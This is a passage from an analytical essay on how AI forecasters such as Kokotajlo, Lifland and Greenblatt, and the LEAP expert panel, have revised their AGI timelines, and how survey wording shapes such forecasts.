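| 2018 | about 2070 (reconstructed) | none on record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 (reconstructed) | none on record |
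| November 2020 | 2030 | none on record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
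| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the team) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the team) |

Part of the fall in Kokotajlo's median from 2070 to 2030, which looks like the most dramatic change of mind in the table, may come from how the record was filled in. In 2018 and early 2020, Kokotajlo gave only the chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which he put at 30% and then 40%. The medians of 2070 and 2050 are later guesses about what those answers implied. If the chance were the same every year, the answers would imply medians of about 2061 and 2047. The November 2020 figure is for a different event, a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI. Nobody can tell how much of the apparent 20-year drop during 2020 was a real change of mind.

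Kokotajlo lowered his median to 2027 in December 2022. Lifland's compilation has him joining OpenAI late that year, and the record contains no other reason for the change. A job at a leading AI company could change a forecast by providing early access to models or by surrounding the forecaster with people who expect AGI soon. But Kokotajlo has written that he joined early in 2022, with a median of 2029. If he joined early, he had worked there for months before his median fell. ChatGPT also came out on 30 November 2022, so the timing alone cannot show whether the job changed his forecast.

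Kokotajlo's median then stayed at 2027 for two years, so his expected wait shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls why Kokotajlo expected AGI so soon. AI systems already seemed very good at most things except long projects, where they have to notice mistakes, change approach and keep going. Companies had done little training to fix that weakness, and a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. Kokotajlo also knew of no benchmark whose trend would reach the maximum score later than 2027.

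### What moved them

The next table sorts the reasons that the two men have given. Some revisions appear more than once because they had several causes.

| Kind of reason | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| New results about AI | November 2025, April 2026, November 2026 | July 2022, December 2024, July 2025, April 2026, November 2026; probably January 2024 |
| Own modelling | January 2026 | December 2024, April 2025, November 2025 |
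| Correction of an error | none | July 2025 |
| New job | December 2022 | none |
| Views of colleagues | February 2025, August 2025, April 2026 | mid-2024; probably January 2024 |

Lifland's first revision has the clearest cause. In 2021 he thought people in AI safety were biased toward short timelines, so he leaned toward later dates. A year later, AI systems scored much higher on MATH and MMLU, standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, than he and other forecasters had predicted. He moved his median forecast from 2060 to 2050.

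Lifland is much less sure why his median then fell by another 15 years, from 2050 to 2035. He has forgotten exactly why it fell to 2038, but suspects that GPT-4 and an earlier update by Ajeya Cotra contributed. For the drop from 2038 to 2035, he remembers only that he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. That could be a good reason to update if they had better arguments, or a bad one if he simply got used to their views. Without notes from the time, he cannot tell which it was.

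Lifland's modelling contributed to each of his revisions in the year from December 2024. Early versions of his timeline model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI systems scored higher than he expected on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. His median moved to 2032, then to 2031 once he had finished two variants of the model. In July 2025 he moved it later, to 2033, after he corrected errors in the model and METR found that AI had slowed experienced developers down. Early results from a replacement model then moved it to 2035, where it had been in mid-2024.

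Lifland may have returned to 2035 for better reasons, so the round trip doesn't make the modelling useless. But it does show that building a model can move a forecast by years in either direction with little news about AI itself. It also helps that he never simply adopted the model's output. In April 2025, the model's two variants gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be confused or leave things out. By August 2026, he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth than the model's medians.

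Other people had more influence on Kokotajlo's revisions in 2025. In February he moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 and credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who extrapolated benchmark scores and then added time for the gaps between benchmarks and real work. But he suspected the argument convinced him because other events, such as slower gains from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), had already changed his intuitions. People can report which argument persuaded them without knowing what made them ready to accept it. When METR's time horizon study came out a few weeks later, Kokotajlo remembers feeling slightly relieved by its graph, but he says most of his move to 2028 had other causes.

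In August 2025, he mentioned a good conversation with Greenblatt and gave a median of the end of 2029. By November he said "around 2030", because progress had been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. In the nine months from April 2025 to January 2026, his median moved by about 29 months. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year, the passage of time would explain nine of those 29 months.

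Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median AGI forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. After that they stopped converging. The two used the same model but still disagreed about which inputs to believe. In August 2026 a reader pointed out that their medians were no closer, although they worked together and saw the same evidence, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

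### How the press read the change

*AI 2027* describes AI that automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, by the end of the year. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began the scenario in early 2024. It had moved later by publication, but Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that 2027 was their mode at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

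By then, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had written in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade. With a median around 2030, Kokotajlo would have given AGI slightly less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2029, so "probably" is just about defensible. But Marcus also concluded that AGI would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and a median around 2030 leaves a substantial chance that it will arrive before then.

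In January 2026, newspapers around the world carried a Guardian story about the team's new model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian version, contrasted the scenario's 2027 date with a new forecast of autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

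That comparison mixes up a mode, 2027, with dates that came from running the model with median inputs. Those inputs were Lifland's, which the project's website displayed by default, although the story was about Kokotajlo. His own median for Automated Coder was late 2029. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. These were large changes, but much smaller than the seven years between 2027 and 2034.

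The reporters were right about the direction and had some of the context. Antena 3 noted that 2027 had been only the "most likely" date and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than that at publication. The team was partly responsible for the confusion, because it had not prominently published its old medians or its new mode, and it later changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also reported that the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, so even a careful reader could find a large delay. But that delay was a change in a model's output, which neither man had fully adopted as his own forecast.

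### From 2030 back to 2027

The medians moved earlier again within three months. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, to the April figures in the first table.

Two changes explain most of Kokotajlo's revision. He cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR had changed its task suite and partly because new models had continued the fast trend. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A rough calculation that assumes steady exponential growth gives a total close to his revision. The faster doubling time would shorten his wait of about 46 months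 by about a year, and the lower threshold would remove 1.6 doublings, or another six months.

About a third of the change in this calculation therefore depends on one person's impression of one model, Opus 4.6. That model also appears in the horizon data that supported the faster doubling time. Using it for two different inputs is not necessarily double counting. But if Kokotajlo was overimpressed with it, or if METR's noisy 12-hour estimate was too high, it would have moved both inputs toward earlier dates.

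The team gave some weight to respected researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner, but noted that many other researchers expected it later. It also considered how accurate the scenario had been so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

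The next revision, in August, was small. The AI Futures Project had added two ways to estimate when Automated Coder would arrive, and both gave dates similar to those from the existing method, which used time horizons. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement and became slightly more confident. But the three methods share authors and opinions, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. The team acknowledged that it might have subconsciously chosen inputs that fit its existing views. Lifland had seen results from a simple version before he set some of his inputs, and Kokotajlo adjusted one input toward what Lifland and Greenblatt believed.

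Around this time, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for full AI R&D automation, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Within three months, that estimate seemed late to him. METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In a post that Zvi quotes, Lifland wrote that his median for it had been about 2030.

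The team took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. METR had also found no sign of major bottlenecks ahead. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, although that figure came from informal polls and interviews.

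A result that a forecaster considered very unlikely can justify a very large update, but only if the measurement is reliable. Suppose METR had a 50% chance of reporting an effect this large if it were real, and a 10% chance if the true effect were smaller. A 4% prior probability would then rise to only 17%. To update much further, a forecaster would have to trust METR's estimate more, have other evidence, or conclude that the 4% came from a flawed model. The team had other evidence, including staff surveys and Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated, and it spent part of the post looking for mistakes in its model. It also warned that it had written the post quickly and might have made errors.

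Zvi agreed with the direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. Naam rejects such forecasts because they do not fit data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The two sides rely on data from different companies. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not released comparable detail about real work, while METR's investigation covered only Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, both sides could be right about the companies they studied, and the timeline for the leading company could still be short.

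### Greenblatt's two reversals

Greenblatt forecasts when AI research and development will be fully automated. He gives probabilities for fixed dates, which makes his revisions easier to judge than a list of medians would.

| Date of forecast | By the start of 2029 | By the start of 2033 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 50% | start of 2033 |
| August 2025 | 15% | 45% | after the start of 2033 |
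| March 2026 | about 26% | above 50% | about 2031 |

At the start of 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought very fast progress was plausible that year, perhaps enough for a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He noted that the horizon was growing faster than its historical average, but that progress had come without any very large jump, despite much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and several larger training runs. He thought much of the speed-up could have been a single bump when OpenAI released o3.

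GPT-5 was therefore better than the long-run trend predicted, yet Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in response. This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, because he had given a lot of weight to an even faster year, and GPT-5 was evidence against that. The passage of time explains little of the change. If the chance of full automation were the same every year, seven months without it would have lowered his 25% only to about 22%, and almost nobody expected it in 2025 anyway.

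He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. If that rate continued, AI systems would need about four years to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month. He saw only a 25% chance of reaching that level by the start of 2028, because the horizon would have to double every 96 days. Once AI reached that level, he guessed that automating all research engineering would take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research between three months and a year and a half. His biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo was about superexponential growth. Greenblatt thought there was a 10–15% chance that it would double the pace before AI could reliably do month-long tasks, while Kokotajlo thought the chance was about 35%.

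A reader asked whether this read too much into a single release. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run and good enough to match competitors, which would make it weak evidence of what the company could build. Greenblatt had looked at the whole year's models, which partly answers the objection, but his forecast still depended on models that companies had chosen to release.

In November he was still sceptical of very early dates. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected events to clearly prove Anthropic's prediction wrong by mid-2027. He did expect impressive systems by early that year. He thought they might roughly double the speed of research engineering at AI companies and succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day.

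### What his own agents changed

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 then exceeded his expectations. He did not consider this alone a large update, since some models will always be better than expected. But Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again soon after. He also had a more specific reason to revise his timelines, which came from his own experiments with software tasks that require no new ideas and that an AI system can check easily and cheaply.

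Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the experiments. Greenblatt wrote software that coordinates several AI agents, spent one to two hours writing guidance, and gave the agents two projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. One project approached or beat a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other seemed likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Both had low-quality code.

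Depending on which ends of Greenblatt's ranges are right, the agents did somewhere between 1% and a third of each project. That was still much more than he had expected. He had thought the time horizon on such tasks would be about four times the horizon on METR's suite. He now estimated that it was about 20 times as long, and thought well over 100 times was plausible. Four times METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is 48 hours, a little more than a working week, and 20 times is 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt's range for these tasks was a month to several years.

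He thinks the difference comes from whether an agent can check its own work. An agent can write a set of tests, try to pass them, and keep correcting itself for a very long time, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result. He already knew that companies can train AI more easily on work that a computer can score, but he had not fully considered that agents can use the same scores to correct themselves while they work.

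Greenblatt's experiments are useful evidence because they show how performance changes when an agent can test everything it does, which a chart of time horizons from METR's suite cannot show. They also gave him reasons for caution. His agents often stopped too early, set poor priorities and had to be nudged to continue. On a difficult AI research task, they made only a few days' to slightly more than a week's progress, because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing among them. Much AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgement, so he did not assume that success on checkable software would carry over to it.

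Greenblatt also expected companies to increase training computation substantially in 2026, and thought that better coordinating software would unlock abilities that existing models already had. All this raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to "a bit below 30%", which he put more precisely at about 26%. An update of that size implies that the combined evidence was only about twice as likely if automation was coming by then as if it was not. This was a modest update, given that he had been wrong by a factor of five about the size of tasks that AI agents can do.

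In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Greenblatt gave a 25th percentile of mid-2028 for full automation. After thinking more carefully, he gave a 26% chance by the end of 2028, which moved his forecast nearly half a year later without any new model or test result. He knows he may change such precise figures again, but he keeps them because he expects rounding to make his forecasts slightly worse.

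Greenblatt's median for AI R&D parity, the point at which a company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020, was early 2031. Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030. Greenblatt's median for TED-AI was about three and a half years later than his median for parity, but he expected the wait between them to be only about 1.75 years if parity came before 2035. The two figures differ because each step has some chance of taking very long, and those chances add up. Readers who subtract one median from another therefore tend to overestimate how long a forecaster expects the last step to take.

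Greenblatt went from 25% to 15% and back to 26% in little more than a year. Up to half of perfectly rational forecasters could follow such a path, because under probability theory a Bayesian at 25% has at most an 88% chance of falling to 15%, and from there at most a 58% chance of rising to 26%. His August conclusion soon looked wrong to him, but that does not show that he reasoned badly in August.

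Greenblatt may have underestimated progress again in 2026. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, while the AI Futures Project derived a figure of 1.7 times from METR's report.

### How far these records can be trusted

Personal use of AI matters less in these histories than one might expect. Lifland never names it as a main reason, Kokotajlo clearly does so only once, for Opus 4.6, and it is central only for Greenblatt. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both became more impressed in early 2026, when many programmers were also changing their minds about coding agents. Wiblin points out that a broad index of AI ability had been rising two to three times as fast since September 2024, more than a year before that. Greenblatt's experiments did more than make that trend feel real, because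 he could compare the result with a specific earlier expectation, the fourfold gap.

Outsiders cannot check much of his account, however. He did not disclose what the two large projects were, and he estimated for himself how much human work the agents had done. No one has timed a person on a project of that size, so he had to imagine how long the work would take without AI, as the participants in METR's developer trial did.

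Hindsight is a bigger problem for the older forecasts. Lifland wrote down several of his reasons long after the event, when he knew how AI had developed, and people naturally remember the causes that still seem sensible. The question also changed. Kokotajlo's entries include a point of no return and the automation of 99% of remote jobs as well as TED-AI. Until August 2026, the team had not decided whether its forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI down. The team now assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible, which would make the dates earlier even if nobody's view of the technology had changed.

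People are also more likely to write a long post when they have changed their minds. Greenblatt's two main posts both announce large revisions, so they may make him look more changeable than he is. People who publish their timelines for years also tend to think about AI for a living and to believe that the date matters a great deal, so they are a poor sample of evaluators in general.

The three cases are also not independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland write their forecasts together, Greenblatt's opinions have influenced Kokotajlo's, and all three rely on METR. When all three revise their forecasts in the same direction, they may be responding to the same measurement or to one another. Three independent forecasters would provide stronger evidence, even with shorter records.

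The AI Futures Project's quarterly updates avoid some of these problems because the team publishes its reasons at the time and reports small changes as well as large ones. The updates would be more useful if each forecaster also gave, every quarter, the probability of reaching the same milestone by the same fixed date, and wrote down in advance what result would change that probability.

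## Panels that ask the same people again or ask what would change their minds

To learn how specialists in general revise their forecasts, researchers need to survey a larger group than three closely connected forecasters, and to do so more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute set up such a group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. The institute surveys the panel about once a month and plans to continue through 2028.

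### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts of the kind policymakers would consult. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Only 20 of the industry members work at one of five leading AI companies, according to the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who earned that title through accurate forecasts of world events, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

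For most quantities, panelists give a median and also a 25th and a 75th percentile. The institute can therefore separate each person's own uncertainty from the disagreement between people:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variance in the panel's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. The range for the whole panel is therefore about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as wide as one expert's range, so a policymaker who consults one expert and accepts that person's range will be overconfident.

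Profession explains little of the disagreement. When the institute compared the four groups of experts in pairs, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Moderate differences could still exist, because most groups have only about 70 members and opinions within each group vary widely. Still, the result gives little support to the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and people in the industry are enthusiastic.

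### The same question nine months later

Most waves of the survey contain new questions, so a monthly panel does not automatically produce monthly revisions. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Despite the paper's title, the repeated question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, and panelists had not given an AGI date in the first wave that could be compared with a new one.

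The panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist divided 100% probability between the levels, which gives an expected level. The table shows each group's mean expected level among people who answered both times.

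| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The first two rows cover the same 264 people over time, so new members can't shift the average, but about a third of the original experts and superforecasters are missing from the comparison. If the people who left were less impressed by AI than those who stayed, the true change was smaller.

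Individuals moved much more than the averages did. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level, and 11% fell by more than a level. A bell curve that fits those shares has a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. Some of this variation is probably noise, because someone whose opinion hasn't changed could easily answer such a loose question differently nine months later. But even if all of it were noise, it would move an average of 200 experts by only about 0.06 levels, so the experts' rise of 0.20 is probably a real change of opinion.

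The experts' forecasts changed little between the two waves. Across everyone who answered in each wave, the average probability that AI will be at least a technology of the century by 2040 rose from 63% to 70%, and the average for at least a technology of the millennium rose from 32% to 35%. Between the waves, the longest time horizon that METR had measured more than tripled, from about three and a half hours to 12 hours. The panelists may have already expected much of that progress, or they may think that AI's effect on society in 2040 depends mostly on other things, such as how quickly businesses adopt it.

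### When the panel expects AGI

The eighth wave also asked about AGI, which the institute defined as an AI system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year in which they expect that agreement if it happens.

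The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI arrives this century. Assuming it does, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' overall median is closer to 2057 than to 2050. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

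A few weeks earlier, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had been about mid-2029. TED-AI has to match top experts, which is a harder test of ability than the institute's 90th percentile. The institute's version also requires a commercial release, a low enough price and the agreement of most of the panel. Those conditions could add some years, but hardly 20, so most of the gap must come from different expectations about AI.

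### Forecasting METR's time horizon

The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure, so its forecasts can be compared more closely with those of METR's own staff. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

The experts' forecast implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. When Jurkovic polled METR's staff late in 2025, their answers implied that the 50% horizon would double about every four and a half months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would have reached about five and a half hours over the same period. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was almost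 as long as the panel's year-end forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

Panelists also estimated when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile, because going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 more doublings. Spreading those over at least three years would require the doubling time to lengthen from seven months to about two and a half years. Some experts may have expected such a slowdown. Others probably chose a year that felt reasonable without working out what the trend implied, much as Cotra did in January when she forecast a 24-hour horizon.

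Panelists have less time for such calculations than METR's staff, who work with these trends every day. The first three surveys had 18 questions in total, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about seven minutes on each question and its written explanation.

Other forecasts by the panel also proved too cautious. In the fourth wave, late in 2025, experts predicted the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The result is less dramatic than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. The best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

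The panel's forecast for mathematics is a clearer case. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. At a constant yearly rate, a 60% chance over 15 years implies only about a 6% chance of success in the first year.

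### Two speeds of revision

Panels and evaluators have both moved toward shorter timelines. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecasters and finds that every group shortened its estimates in recent years. But the evaluators' public revisions look much larger. Cotra raised her forecast for the time horizon at least fourfold in seven weeks, while the LEAP experts moved by a fifth of a level in nine months.

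Part of the contrast comes from comparing individuals with an average. Some panel members moved by more than a level too, but their changes largely cancel out in the average. Large revisions by specialists also attract more attention than small ones, such as the slight shortening of timelines in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The questions also differ. Cotra revised a forecast about software tasks for the end of the same year, and one new model can be strong evidence about that. It should change a forecast of AI's importance in 2040 less. Cotra also reconsidered the chance that AI research would be almost fully automated in 2026, a more distant consequence, and left it at 10%.

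The time horizon forecasts are the fairest comparison because both groups predicted nearly the same thing. The METR staff expected much faster growth than the panel did, although the staff answered several months earlier and had seen fewer results. This supports the view that evaluators know more about short-term progress in what they measure. It does not show that their AGI dates are better, since those also depend on how much a longer software horizon matters for AGI.

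### How wording changes the answer

Before comparing two groups, readers need to know that both answered the same question. LEAP's best-known early result was first reported as the answer to a different question from the one asked. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality.

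A share of votes and a probability can be very different, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scores forecasts by squared error, so this is her best answer. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. She would answer 23% only if she expected the whole panel to judge correctly and agree.

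Few panelists are likely to have worked this out during a survey, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, arguing that a vote in 2030 can be scored, while opinions about whether progress was "rapid" cannot. The corrected sentence is accurate, but nobody can recover the probabilities the experts had in mind. titotal recommends asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that can be scored.

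Guessing what colleagues will say also adds error. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which 269 AI researchers estimated the probability that researchers in their field would assign to AI having subjective experience by 2034. Their guesses had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, even though they were all guessing the same number.

A commenter on titotal's post also objected that the "slow" scenario already includes a lot of progress. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, while forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Panelists who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, but the label may have suggested that they should expect at least this much.

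Summaries can mislead even when the question is clear. In the fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them thought an early win would mean little. The test includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps AI, and with new systems entering every two weeks, one might beat the baseline by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but its point applies to any benchmark, because an early date for passing a test is a short timeline only if the forecaster thinks the test measures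 something important.

Large surveys of AI researchers show that the wording of a question can change the forecast dates by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the newest large survey about human-level AI, conducted in autumn 2023. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

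*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later date to the time businesses need to adopt the technology. That explanation is doubtful, because respondents were told in both questions to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. People may instead think of something short and well defined when they read "task", but of responsibility, colleagues and unexpected problems when they read "occupation".

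Even when the definition stays the same, researchers tend to give earlier dates when asked for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving than when asked for the chance that it will arrive by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Both surveys used the same wording, which makes the shift credible, since a change of wording could have created or hidden all of it. However, each survey had its own sample of researchers.

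### Asking in advance what would matter

Researchers can also study revision by asking people what they would believe if a particular result occurred. LEAP now does this for the consequences of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. These answers show how much experts think the speed of progress matters, without their having to predict that speed.

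METR and the institute applied the same idea to evaluations in a pilot study, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025). They recruited ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience in AI research or forecasting AI progress. Participants estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029, first unconditionally and then assuming that AI had achieved certain results by 2027.

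The study measured progress by effective compute, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. If a model is trained with twice the computation, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute rises fourfold. Progress counted as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. That would mean cubing the annual growth factor, so fourfold growth a year would have to become 64-fold.

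The median expert gave this an unconditional probability of 20%, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When participants supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

Neither group would have changed its views much if AI systems scored above human level on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. A failure would have changed their views a lot, but the study asked only about success. Participants also doubted that the benchmark covered enough of AI research. One wrote that it seemed to miss novelty and open-ended planning, and another expected developers to train models for the test without giving them broader skills.

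METR concluded that month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but that holds only if AI succeeds at them. Suppose both groups gave success a 30% chance and each median were one person's forecast. By conservation of expected evidence, failure would then lower the superforecasters from 8% to about 4% and leave the experts at almost 20%, widening the gap to 16 points. An evaluation can therefore narrow or widen a disagreement, depending on the result.

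It is also unclear why the experts barely changed their answers. They may have thought that even excellent AI researchers would run short of computing power, or that two years was too little time for the effect to appear. Several experts could also have changed their answers a lot without affecting the median, which for eight people is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers. METR warns that some of the study's averages are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

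Another condition had a much larger effect on the experts. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained far more sceptical. Forecasters would have to infer less from the panel's agreement than from a test score, because the specialists would already have judged whether the AI's skills were enough for real research.

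Experts and superforecasters disagreed about what would happen to society even when they assumed the same acceleration in research. The study asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Most experts took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about that, and they also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme outcomes.

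The large revisions that followed METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 fit the pilot's results, since that report measured the acceleration of AI progress directly. Such evidence persuades people because they don't have to make the uncertain inference from a model's test score to its effect on research. But it can appear only once the acceleration has begun. A test based on month-long projects could give an earlier warning, though people would argue more about what the result means.

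## How short-range AI forecasts have scored

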